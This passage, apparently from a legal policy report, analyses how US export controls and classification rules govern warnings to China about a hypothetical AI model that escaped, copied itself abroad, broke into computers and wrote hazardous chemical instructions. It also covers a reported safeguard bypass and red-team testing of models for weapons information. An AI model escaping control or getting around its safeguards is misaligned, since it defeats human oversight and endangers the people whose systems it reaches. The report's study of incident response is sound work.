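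BIS let the temporary license expire in August 2020 but made the provision on vulnerabilities permanent, because companies had said that security updates depended on cooperation with Huawei. The disclosure must also relate to security research that is critical to existing networks and equipment. If the escaped model used a flaw in a phone company's Huawei equipment, a developer might be able to explain the flaw to Huawei under this provision, but could not use it to explain how the model compressed itself. DLA Piper's *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020) explains that BIS had also let companies share some technology with Huawei for work on technical standards. BIS created no equivalent for incident response in general.

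The suspension lasted much longer than "temporary" suggests. In November 2025, more than six years later, TF-CSIRT's directory still showed Huawei as a non-member. Huawei may have returned since. The tracking site Ransomware.live attributed its Huawei entry to TF-CSIRT in March 2026 (*8 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*), but to FIRST in July (*22 CSIRTs / CERTs in China*). This is weak evidence, since the site collects entries from other directories and may have made a mistake. FIRST does not appear to have announced Huawei's return.

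ONVIF, an industry forum for security equipment, suspended Huawei and two other listed companies, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, in October 2019. It later restored the two camera makers to full participation, according to SDM's *Hikvision, Dahua Reinstated to Full ONVIF Standards Participation*.

### Items B and C with three recipients

The table applies the same rules to the sample report. It assumes that the developer itself sends the information, that none of it is on the control list, and that the third recipient is formally part of Chinese military intelligence.

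| Recipient | Item B: addresses and file fingerprints | Item C: what the model did | Item C with reusable technical methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian ministry, not listed | No license | No license | Not normally |
| Laboratory on the Entity List | No license | No license | License needed, probably refused |
| Emergency team within military intelligence | Unclear, because it may be "support" | Unclear, for the same reason | License needed, probably refused |

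The listed laboratory can receive enough information to search its own machines for the model. If it asks for a copy of a fingerprinted file, the developer would need a license. The developer might do better to have a US official give items B and C to the military team, because section 744.6 makes an exception for government employees performing official duties.

The civilian ministry is the easiest recipient to share with, but it may need the laboratory's help to understand the technical methods. The developer could ask the ministry to promise not to share those methods with anyone on the Entity List. If the ministry agreed, it would lose the help of some of the Chinese engineers best able to explain what the model was doing.

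## Controls on model weights and on access to models

The ministry's engineers may want more than a written account of the incident. They could ask the developer for the model's weights, remote access to the model or a fuller description of it. With the weights, they could run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards by further training and keep it after the emergency. With remote access, they would send questions to the model on the developer's servers, and the developer could record each question and cut off access at any time. A description would give them only the information the developer chose to include.

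The developer can usually send a description (item F) to an unlisted civilian ministry without a license. Item G is the weights or access to the model, and in 2026 Commerce changed how it treats both.

### The weights and control number 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world and added model weights to the control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the entry applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Developers would have needed authorisation to send these weights to many countries. The rule also covered certain weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology.

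BIS exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, however much computation was used to train it, so the entry would have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. A license exception allowed companies from the United States and certain allies to export controlled weights to most places, but not to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The developer of a leading closed model would therefore have needed a license to send item G to Beijing.

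Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had instructed enforcement officials not to enforce it. Commerce also said it would rescind the rule, but left it in the regulations for another eighteen months.

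In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The AI Diffusion Rule would remain law until Commerce formally rescinded it. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters of model weights to keep checking their transactions against the rule, since the government has five years to bring a case. That summer, sending the item G weights to China without a license was therefore illegal, although Commerce had said it would not punish anyone for it.

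The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) resolved the contradiction on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS removed 4E091 from the control list but kept some of the 2025 provisions on chips. The new rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

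The unpublished weights of a general-purpose model are now probably EAR99. This is an inference from the general rules, because BIS does not appear to have said how it classifies weights without 4E091. If the inference is right, a US developer could send its best model to an unlisted Chinese ministry without a license, even though it would need a license to send the chips that trained the model. The developer would still need a license if the recipient were on the Entity List or in military intelligence, and perhaps if it had specially designed the model to produce hacking tools.

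A developer would almost certainly call BIS before sending the weights, and BIS could forbid the transfer by letter the same day. BIS could also add a new entry to its control list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS might use 0Y521, a holding category on that list, once it has decided which technical features of a model concern it.

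In the sample report, though, the weights have already left the country if the model copied itself to servers in Guangzhou. Chinese engineers who find an infected machine may then have most of item G without having to request it. They might still need the developer's help to decrypt the copy or to find out whether it is complete.

It is unclear whether the escape itself counts as an export by the developer. The EAR's definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the United States, but BIS does not appear to have considered software that transfers itself abroad. If the weights are EAR99, this matters only where the recipient triggers a license requirement, for example if the servers belong to Huawei Cloud. But civil liability under the EAR is strict, so the developer's lawyer might hesitate to let it confirm in writing where the model went, which is part of item A.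 General Prohibition 10 of the EAR also forbids people to use or service an item they know was exported illegally. On a strict reading, it could prevent the developer from helping Huawei analyse the escaped copy.

### Is remote access an export?

BIS has long held, in advisory opinions (written answers to exporters' questions), that a foreigner who uses a program on an American server has not received an export. In January 2009 it advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the user must not be able to download the software or receive any code, license key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown also cites a 2011 opinion that takes the same view, and notes that all three are still on BIS's website and that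 companies rely on them.

On this view, a Chinese investigator could question a model on a server in Virginia without a license, because the model would stay on the server. The Entity List should not prevent this either, since it restricts exports of items. An engineer from Zhipu could question the model, even though they could not receive an EAR99 explanation of how the model compressed itself. However, the model's answers might contain controlled technology, and the rule against supporting Chinese military intelligence would still apply to the developer.

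Investigators of a serious incident would probably want more access than an ordinary customer gets. They might ask to watch the model's internal activity while it answers, to retrain it, or to read the source code of the programs around it. The opinions cover use of a hosted program and would not protect a developer that showed investigators source code or let them copy part of the weights.

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was pending in June 2026 and does not appear to have become law since. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

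BIS's November rule on "remote access" concerns access to chips. Under the new section 744.24, an exporter needs a license to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) presents the measure as a response to remote access to "chips and servers". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) also describes it as a limit on chip sales to foreign data centres.

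Renting chips gives a company more freedom than querying someone else's model, because it can run what it likes on the chips, including training a model of its own. The November rule does not appear to make querying a model an export, and a few investigators running tests would probably use far less computing power than 750 chips provide. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position on remote access without overturning it. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent also proposed the incident channel, so his department could have used the rule to clarify whether foreign investigators may use a model, but it did not.

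### The order to Anthropic

In June, Commerce had taken the opposite view of access to models. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The law firm HSF Kramer describes it as essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 because of its skill at hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and had approved its release.

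Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised this with the White House. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a day of tense calls followed between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The officials believed that Amazon had proved there was a threat to national security, and Amodei could not persuade them otherwise.

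On 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a license. BIS does not have to publish such letters or ask for comments first. Just Security explains that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, often before it issues a wider public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners, and HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

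Lutnick gave two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, part of the rule on military intelligence. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models.

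Lutnick's letter of 26 June reopened Mythos 5 to listed organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, but left Fable 5 restricted. Anthropic described the listed organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

When Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, Anthropic said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, according to DW. The company had agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Other developers can learn very little from his statement about what they would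 have to do to get a similar order lifted.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to its law firm (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). The court therefore did not decide whether using a model remotely is an export, and Commerce could try the same approach again.

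Kessler defended the process before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that the order did not go through interagency review and that Kessler said it did not have to. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their approval. Kessler would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call".

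### The arguments over the order

The government's concern was serious because a model that can find unknown software flaws and write the code to exploit them would be valuable to a hostile intelligence service. Mayer Brown, which questions much of the order's legal basis, accepts that the public record supports Commerce's finding of risk. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged Anthropic for hours to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that a government cannot take a capability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. A practical argument for the order's worldwide scope is that a Chinese spy could have avoided a ban on users in China alone by opening an account in Canada.

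Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts similarly argued in an open letter that the order took a good tool away from defenders without denying attackers much, because security teams use several comparable models every day and Chinese open-weight models are only months behind.

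Hoefer explains how the two sides could be arguing from different standards. If the government controls a model because of what it adds to the tools already available, Anthropic's reply is strong. If the government controls any model with a dangerous capability, the existence of similar models is irrelevant, but then almost every leading model could need a license. Commerce has not published a standard that would show which approach it took. The facts are also uncertain. Hoefer mentions a security researcher who saw the Amazon work and considered it defensive research, and a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised the reported access.

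The legal objections are stronger than the factual ones. Commerce treated online use of a model as a release of technology, which contradicts the three advisory opinions. Section 744.22 covers the military intelligence services of particular countries, and Mayer Brown calls using it to require licenses worldwide unprecedented. The firm also notes that Lutnick did not identify the item that the models were supposed to help develop, produce or use, although such an item is part of the definition of "technology". The EAR's definition does mention "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

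In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June from the office of Representative Sam Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler's answer in July was about the procedure for is-informed letters. That answer may be enough for the military intelligence ground, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip the process for the emerging technology ground.

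Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with a transparent and fair process. Representative Gregory Meeks likewise objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation would mean more national security. He has a point in that a public rule would have taken far longer than a letter, but acting quickly would not have prevented Commerce from publishing its reasons afterwards.

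### Foreign employees and outside researchers

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use its most advanced models without a license. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading AI companies are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban bars most of a company's engineers from using its models. This probably overstates the share barred, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the EAR do not treat as foreign persons. Even so, an incident team could lose the few people who know the failed safeguard well.

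Researchers outside the company lost access too. The British MP Al Carns complained that a foreign government had switched the model off while researchers in Britain were studying it, companies were testing it and hospitals were trying it out. The worldwide shutdown also made it harder for independent experts anywhere, including the United States, to test whether the bypass was as serious as officials thought. In an incident, outside experts would need to do these checks quickly, especially if two governments disagreed about what had happened.

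Under a similar letter, the developer of a faulty model would need a license from the Commerce Department before foreign experts could ask the model even one question. This would apply to British or Japanese government testers as well as engineers from a Chinese ministry, and the usual review by several departments could take weeks.

Commerce could permit an examination much faster by amending the letter. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted organisations by listing them by name, and he could add a foreign investigation team the same way. He would not need the other departments to sign off, so the informality that critics dislike could help in an emergency. However, Commerce may still be slow to act. In June, two weeks passed before it let any foreign users back in, although Anthropic had only 90 minutes to cut them off. Lutnick would also want strong assurances before listing a Chinese team, because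 the letter's stated purpose was to keep the models away from military intelligence in countries such as China.

Commerce is also most likely to send such a letter during an incident, because a model that has broken into computers in several countries would worry officials far more than a disputed bypass. A developer that was free to give Chinese investigators remote access might lose that freedom within hours.

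The June case may also affect whether developers tell Washington about a failed safeguard. A company could reasonably fear that its report would lead to the loss of its best product, and might want to be very sure of the facts before reporting. But Anthropic lost its models after officials decided it was not cooperating, and got them back by working with those officials. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may work better than a lawsuit. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools" to limit a model's spread if they ignore the government's voluntary review of new models. A developer that takes this seriously may report a problem early, before another company does.

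### Item G with and without a letter

The table covers requests from an unlisted civilian ministry involving a closed, general-purpose model, where nobody has reason to expect military intelligence to benefit. Item G hardly matters for an open-weight model, because the ministry can download the weights.

| What the ministry asks for | No letter in force | A letter like the one of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
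| The weights | Probably no license | License needed |
| Remote access | Probably not an export | License needed |
| Tests that the developer's US staff run for it | Depends on what the results contain | Unclear |
| A description of the model | Not normally | Probably the same, unless the letter also covers it |

The developer could probably send the weights lawfully today, but it has good reasons to refuse. The ministry could keep the model, share it with a listed laboratory or remove its safeguards, and the developer could do nothing about it. Remote access is safer for the developer and would let the ministry answer many of the same questions.

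If Commerce has sent a letter, the developer's best option may be to have its American staff run the ministry's tests. The Chinese engineers would write the questions, and an engineer in San Francisco would enter them into the model and send back the answers. Commerce might call this indirect access. The developer could reply that the ministry never used the model and only received some information about it.

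The Chinese government might not trust answers it had not seen the model produce, but its engineers could put the same questions to the copy on their own machines. Similar answers would be some evidence that the escaped model was the ordinary commercial one and that nobody had altered it for an attack.

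## When a model's output is itself controlled information

A model's answer can require an export license even when using the model does not. Suppose the developer's American staff run the Chinese ministry's tests, and the model answers one question with an unpublished method for producing a controlled toxin. Sending that answer to Beijing would require the same license as sending a page from a drug company's confidential manual. Item E raises this problem before the ministry asks any questions, because it concerns hazardous text that the escaped model has already written.

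### Why the author does not matter

The EAR's definition of technology and the ITAR's definition of technical data both depend on what the information is for, and neither mentions an author. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore concludes that both sets of rules already cover text from a model, since a schematic for a missile guidance system is as dangerous in a chat window as in a leaked document. When the article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on this. A developer might have a constitutional argument against these controls, because the First Amendment may give model outputs some protection (Mark and Scher, 2025, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*).

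Models learn largely from public text, and neither set of rules covers information that is already public, so many answers are probably not controlled. But a model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no publication contains, or infer a missing step. Public access to a model also doesn't make its answers published, because the developer sends each answer to one user.

The two sets of rules also differ on what counts as public. Under the EAR, information is public if it is on a website that anyone can read, whereas the ITAR list particular channels, such as bookshops and libraries. Text that a model copied from a website could therefore be outside the EAR but still be technical data under the ITAR.

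### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Just Security article reports a test by the Law Reform Institute, a US group that works on AI policy and export controls. The institute brought in an expert who had analysed for the State Department whether the ITAR covered particular items. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several categories of the US Munitions List. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers did not use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more.

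The institute presents this as a proof of concept. It did not systematically measure how much controlled information the models could produce, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. It is keeping the categories secret to avoid showing people where to look, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. The result also depends on an expert's judgement, since the State Department has not ruled on any of the answers. It is still good evidence that ordinary users could obtain controlled information from public models with little effort.

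The unchecked accuracy of the text behind item E may matter legally. If a set of instructions doesn't work, a lawyer could argue that it is not "necessary" or "required" to produce anything. The definitions do not address this. A developer holding the text would therefore want a specialist to judge whether the instructions are sound before deciding whether the text needs a license.

### Who exports an answer?

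If a user in China gets controlled information from an American model, someone has to be the exporter. The EAR describe the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control sending items abroad. The ITAR do not define the term. The institute argues that the company that developed and deployed the model fits best, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to install. The user is the recipient, so they cannot be the exporter. Civil liability is strict, so the company may be liable even if the user tricked the model. The institute applies this argument only to closed models that the developer runs itself.

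This is a reasonable reading of the rules, but it gives developers a duty they can't reliably carry out. An expert may need hours to decide whether a document is controlled. The answer also depends on the reader's nationality and location, which users can lie about. A developer that blocked every subject the rules cover would lose much of its legitimate business in engineering and research.

The argument is harder to apply to an escaped model. The developer does not decide who uses a copy of the model on a server in Guangzhou, and text that the copy writes there was not sent from the United States. But if the developer retrieves the text and stores it in San Francisco, the stored text is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. If the developer then emails it to a Chinese ministry, the developer is clearly the exporter.

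Export controls can also apply when employees read a model's output inside the company. Just Security warns that a foreign employee who gets controlled information from an unreleased model may have received a deemed export, and that such models may lack the safeguards of public ones. It recommends technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans specify who may see which information and require the company to log access and train its staff.

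A plan like this would help an incident team decide who should open the files the model left behind. Without one, a Chinese engineer might open a log to see which machines the model had reached and find a controlled recipe that neither she nor the colleague who gave her the log knew was there.

### How the rules affect safety testing

There appears to be no public case of export controls delaying an AI incident warning because of something a model wrote. The closest comparison is safety testing, where testers try to make a model produce hazardous text and then have to tell other people what they found.

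*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely. It focuses on the tests developers run before releasing a model. Evaluators give the model tasks related to stages of making a biological weapon and record how easily they can get past its safeguards. The prompts, the answers and the final report may all contain controlled information. Khawam and Schnabel work at the Law Reform Institute, so the paper is not independent support for the institute's view of model outputs.

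Many of the best people to run these tests are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science* that exposed a weakness in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped fix it. The researchers worked in the United States, Switzerland and Britain. Sharing controlled results with a British colleague in California would be a deemed export to Britain. Getting a license can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests within weeks. A developer may have to delay its release, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

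How serious this is depends on which rules apply. The EAR cover unpublished information on how to produce certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. But they often require no license to share it with nationals of countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate to prevent the spread of chemical and biological weapons. License Exception GOV may also cover some work with foreign governments. The ITAR, which cover biological agents specially designed or modified for military use, are stricter. Their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

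A British biologist could therefore often read EAR-controlled test results without a license, but would need authorisation to read about a militarised version of the same agent. China is not in the Australia Group, so a Chinese colleague would normally need a license even for the EAR-controlled results. One round of testing might involve both agencies and require a separate authorisation for each of several foreign staff.

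American testers also have to consider the rule against US persons supporting the development of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to describe part of that process might worry that she has broken the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think she has not, since testing a model is quite different from developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm it. Her fear seems exaggerated if she works for a developer and keeps the results secure, but the penalties include prison, so she might reasonably want more than her employer's opinion.

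The article explains well how a delay could happen, but its examples are hypothetical, and it names no test that was delayed by a license application. The foreign experts it discusses are mostly Canadian, British or from the European Union, the group for whom the EAR cause the least trouble. The argument is stronger for information under the ITAR, or for experts from countries outside the Australia Group. Developers can avoid some delays by planning ahead, since both agencies can grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. This would suit a company's regular testers better than a foreign specialist it needs to consult for the first time during an incident.

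### OpenAI's request and the evidence of delay

In September 2025, the White House science office invited the public to identify rules that unnecessarily hinder AI (OSTP, 2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, replied on 27 October. He asked BIS and the State Department to issue general authorisations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or to confirm that companies did not need them. The request covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, along with "other sensitive domains". It would have let companies test their models with vetted staff without a lengthy licence process.

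Bloomfield and colleagues take the request as a sign that the rules cause real problems for developers. The request is some evidence of this, because OpenAI runs these tests and knows what its lawyers advise. But the company benefits from lighter regulation, and Lehane did not mention any test that the rules had delayed. Neither agency appears to have replied publicly. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues were still calling for guidance and for a narrow exception for safety testing.

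There is better evidence that Washington can delay foreign testing by cutting off access to the models, rather than by treating the results as controlled information. The June order interrupted research in Britain this way. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites reports that the safeguard bypass had exposed an ability to write working exploit code. Commerce therefore restricted two whole models partly because they could write exploits, which are normally only EAR99.

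In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic explained that only US organisations could use the model for the time being, and that it was working with the government to widen access. But the institute tested OpenAI's Astra the same week, so there was probably no general ban on British testing. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain feared only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

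Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It reportedly wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes an official's reason for the United States to go first: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

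A request delayed a close ally's testers by perhaps two or three weeks, with no reported finding that the tests would break export law. A Chinese ministry would probably face more caution. A clear legal exception might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because a developer that depends on Washington's goodwill may withhold information it could lawfully share.

### Could the same rules encourage testing?

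Export controls can also give developers a reason to test more carefully what a model can produce before releasing it, because a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled biological information to a foreigner. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point themselves, and want the agencies to strengthen the incentive while making the tests easier to run.

The incentive would work better if BIS or the State Department had said that they hold developers responsible for what their models write. It could also backfire, because if a developer tests thoroughly and finds a problem, prosecutors could use that knowledge to argue that a later violation was willful. A developer that never looked would still be strictly liable for a civil penalty but would be harder to prosecute. Some companies might therefore test less thoroughly or avoid writing down what they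 find, and an incident team would then have less information to explain what the model could do.

This probably doesn't outweigh the pressure to test. A developer has other strong reasons to find out whether its model can help someone make a weapon, including its reputation and the risk to the public. The rules probably affect who takes part in a test and who hears about the results more than whether the test happens.

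### Item E and what the ministry can learn

The Chinese ministry may ask for the text behind item E or an explanation of why the model was able to write it. The table applies to the case where the text describes how to make a dangerous chemical, the ministry is civilian and unlisted, and no BIS letter covers the information. The answers are inferred from the general rules, because neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have applied them to a case like this.

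| What the developer sends | What the ministry could do with it | License needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Check whether the method works, or use it | Yes, if it is unpublished technology for a controlled chemical |
| The type of text | Judge the danger and call the right experts | Probably not |
| The fact that a safeguard failed | Look for similar failures in Chinese models | Probably not |
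| The prompt that got past the safeguard | Reproduce the failure, and perhaps the text | Unclear |

Before sending the full text, the developer would need a chemist to identify what it describes and a lawyer to find the right entry on the control list. Someone would also have to check whether the method was already public. If the text concerned a chemical weapon on the Munitions List, the ITAR would apply, and the State Department's policy is to deny licenses for China. If the chemical were dangerous but on neither list, the text might be only EAR99. Sending it would still be a bad idea if the method worked, since a leak from the ministry could expose it to someone who wanted to use it.

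The type of text a model produced is much easier to share than the text itself. A sentence such as "the model wrote instructions for making a nerve agent" does not help anyone make one, so it should fall outside the definition of technology. The developer could probably name the chemical too. That would let Chinese hospitals prepare the right treatment, which they could not do if the warning mentioned only a "chemical hazard".

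The ministry would then want to know whether the instructions work. A yes or no reveals little if the ministry's experts haven't seen the text. But if they have found a copy on an infected machine, an American chemist who tells them which step is wrong may be giving them the missing technology. She could instead say that the method is a serious danger without explaining how to correct it.

The ministry can be told that a safeguard failed without being told any chemistry. It would then know that the model may produce more hazardous text, and that other models with similar protection may be vulnerable. A prompt that gets past the safeguard may contain no chemistry either, but it could be almost as dangerous as the text, because anyone with a copy of the escaped model could enter it and get the instructions. A lawyer could argue that the prompt is not technology for making the chemical, because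 it only makes the model supply that technology. BIS might reply that the legal test is what the information lets someone do, and that this prompt lets its user get a recipe.

The developer could help the ministry find the text without sending it. If the model saved the text as a file, the file's fingerprint (item B) would let Chinese investigators search their own machines for it and isolate any copies. They would then see the text, but only because it was already on their machines. The search would find only exact copies, since even a small change to a file normally changes its fingerprint.

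The developer can give the full text and the prompt to American officials, since they are not foreign persons. On 9 October, President Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. The US government may therefore have the text before the Chinese government receives any warning, and US government chemists could judge how dangerous it is.

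## What US classification allows officials to tell a foreign government

Once American officials have the developer's report, they can decide whether to pass it to Beijing. Export controls exempt much of the government's own business, so the officials' main legal concern is classification. Before they repeat item C or item H over the incident channel, they must know whether it is classified and, if so, who can approve its release. The government does not appear to have explained publicly how these rules apply to an AI incident, so this section's conclusions about the sample report are inferences from the general rules.

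### The four conditions for classifying information

President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the current classification rules. No later order appears to have replaced it, since the implementing regulations in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still followed its section numbers in August 2026. An official may classify information for the first time only if all four conditions in the table are met.

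| Condition | Item C in the developer's files | Item H, the intercept |
|---|---|---|
| An official with written authority to classify makes the decision | Not met | Met |
| The government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government | Not met | Met |
| The information concerns a listed subject | Possibly | Met, as intelligence sources or methods |
| The official expects its disclosure to damage national security, and can describe the damage | Possibly | Almost certainly met |

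The order lists eight subjects: military plans and weapons; information from foreign governments; intelligence and cryptology; foreign relations; scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security; programmes to protect nuclear materials; vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure; and weapons of mass destruction. An account of how an escaped model broke into computers could easily fit the entries on technology or vulnerabilities. The developer's account still fails the second condition, because the developer is a private company that made the discovery with its own staff and money.

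The classification level depends on how much damage disclosure is expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. National security includes foreign relations as well as defence, so officials could classify an assessment because releasing it would embarrass an ally or anger Beijing. They may not classify it merely to hide a mistake or save an agency from embarrassment, for example if officials had tested the model and found nothing wrong. If they have significant doubt about whether information needs classifying, the order requires them to leave it unclassified.

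### What changes when the government receives the developer's findings

Sending item C to the US government does not classify it, but the government controls the copy it receives, so an authorised official could classify that copy if the other conditions were met. The developer's original would remain privately held. The order's penalties apply to officials and to the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, not to companies in general, so classifying the copy would not stop the developer's engineers from sharing the original abroad.

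Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the conditions for classification. For example, if the developer reports 40 infected addresses and an intelligence agency sorts them by the importance of their owners, the sorted list might reveal which Chinese networks the United States understands well, even though each address is harmless by itself.

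A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Access alone would not classify a model or its developer's knowledge of it, because an official would still have to apply the four conditions. But the government owns the results of its own tests. If its testers found that a model could copy itself between machines, they could have that finding classified even if the developer later discovered the same thing.

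The framework may involve more secrecy than the order's voluntary terms suggest. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether developers have signed agreements that limit what they may say about the tests.

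Under Obama's order, a government contractor that produces information it believes needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The order defines "information" by the same test of government ownership or control, so a defence contract should not bring a company's ordinary commercial research under this rule. But if the escaped model were a version the developer had built for the armed forces, the company might have to hold back item C until the agency decided.

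The government may also tell the developer something classified in return. Suppose the NSA tells an engineer with a security clearance that the model has reached a particular Chinese data centre. She is not allowed to pass this on. If she then finds the same data centre in the company's logs, she can use the logs, but she would want dated records to show that she was not repeating what the NSA told her.

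### Laws that can reach private information

Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to the rule that private discoveries start out unclassified. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. A bomb design is secret even if no official has marked it, so people often call such information "born secret". Obama's order leaves the handling of Restricted Data to the Act.

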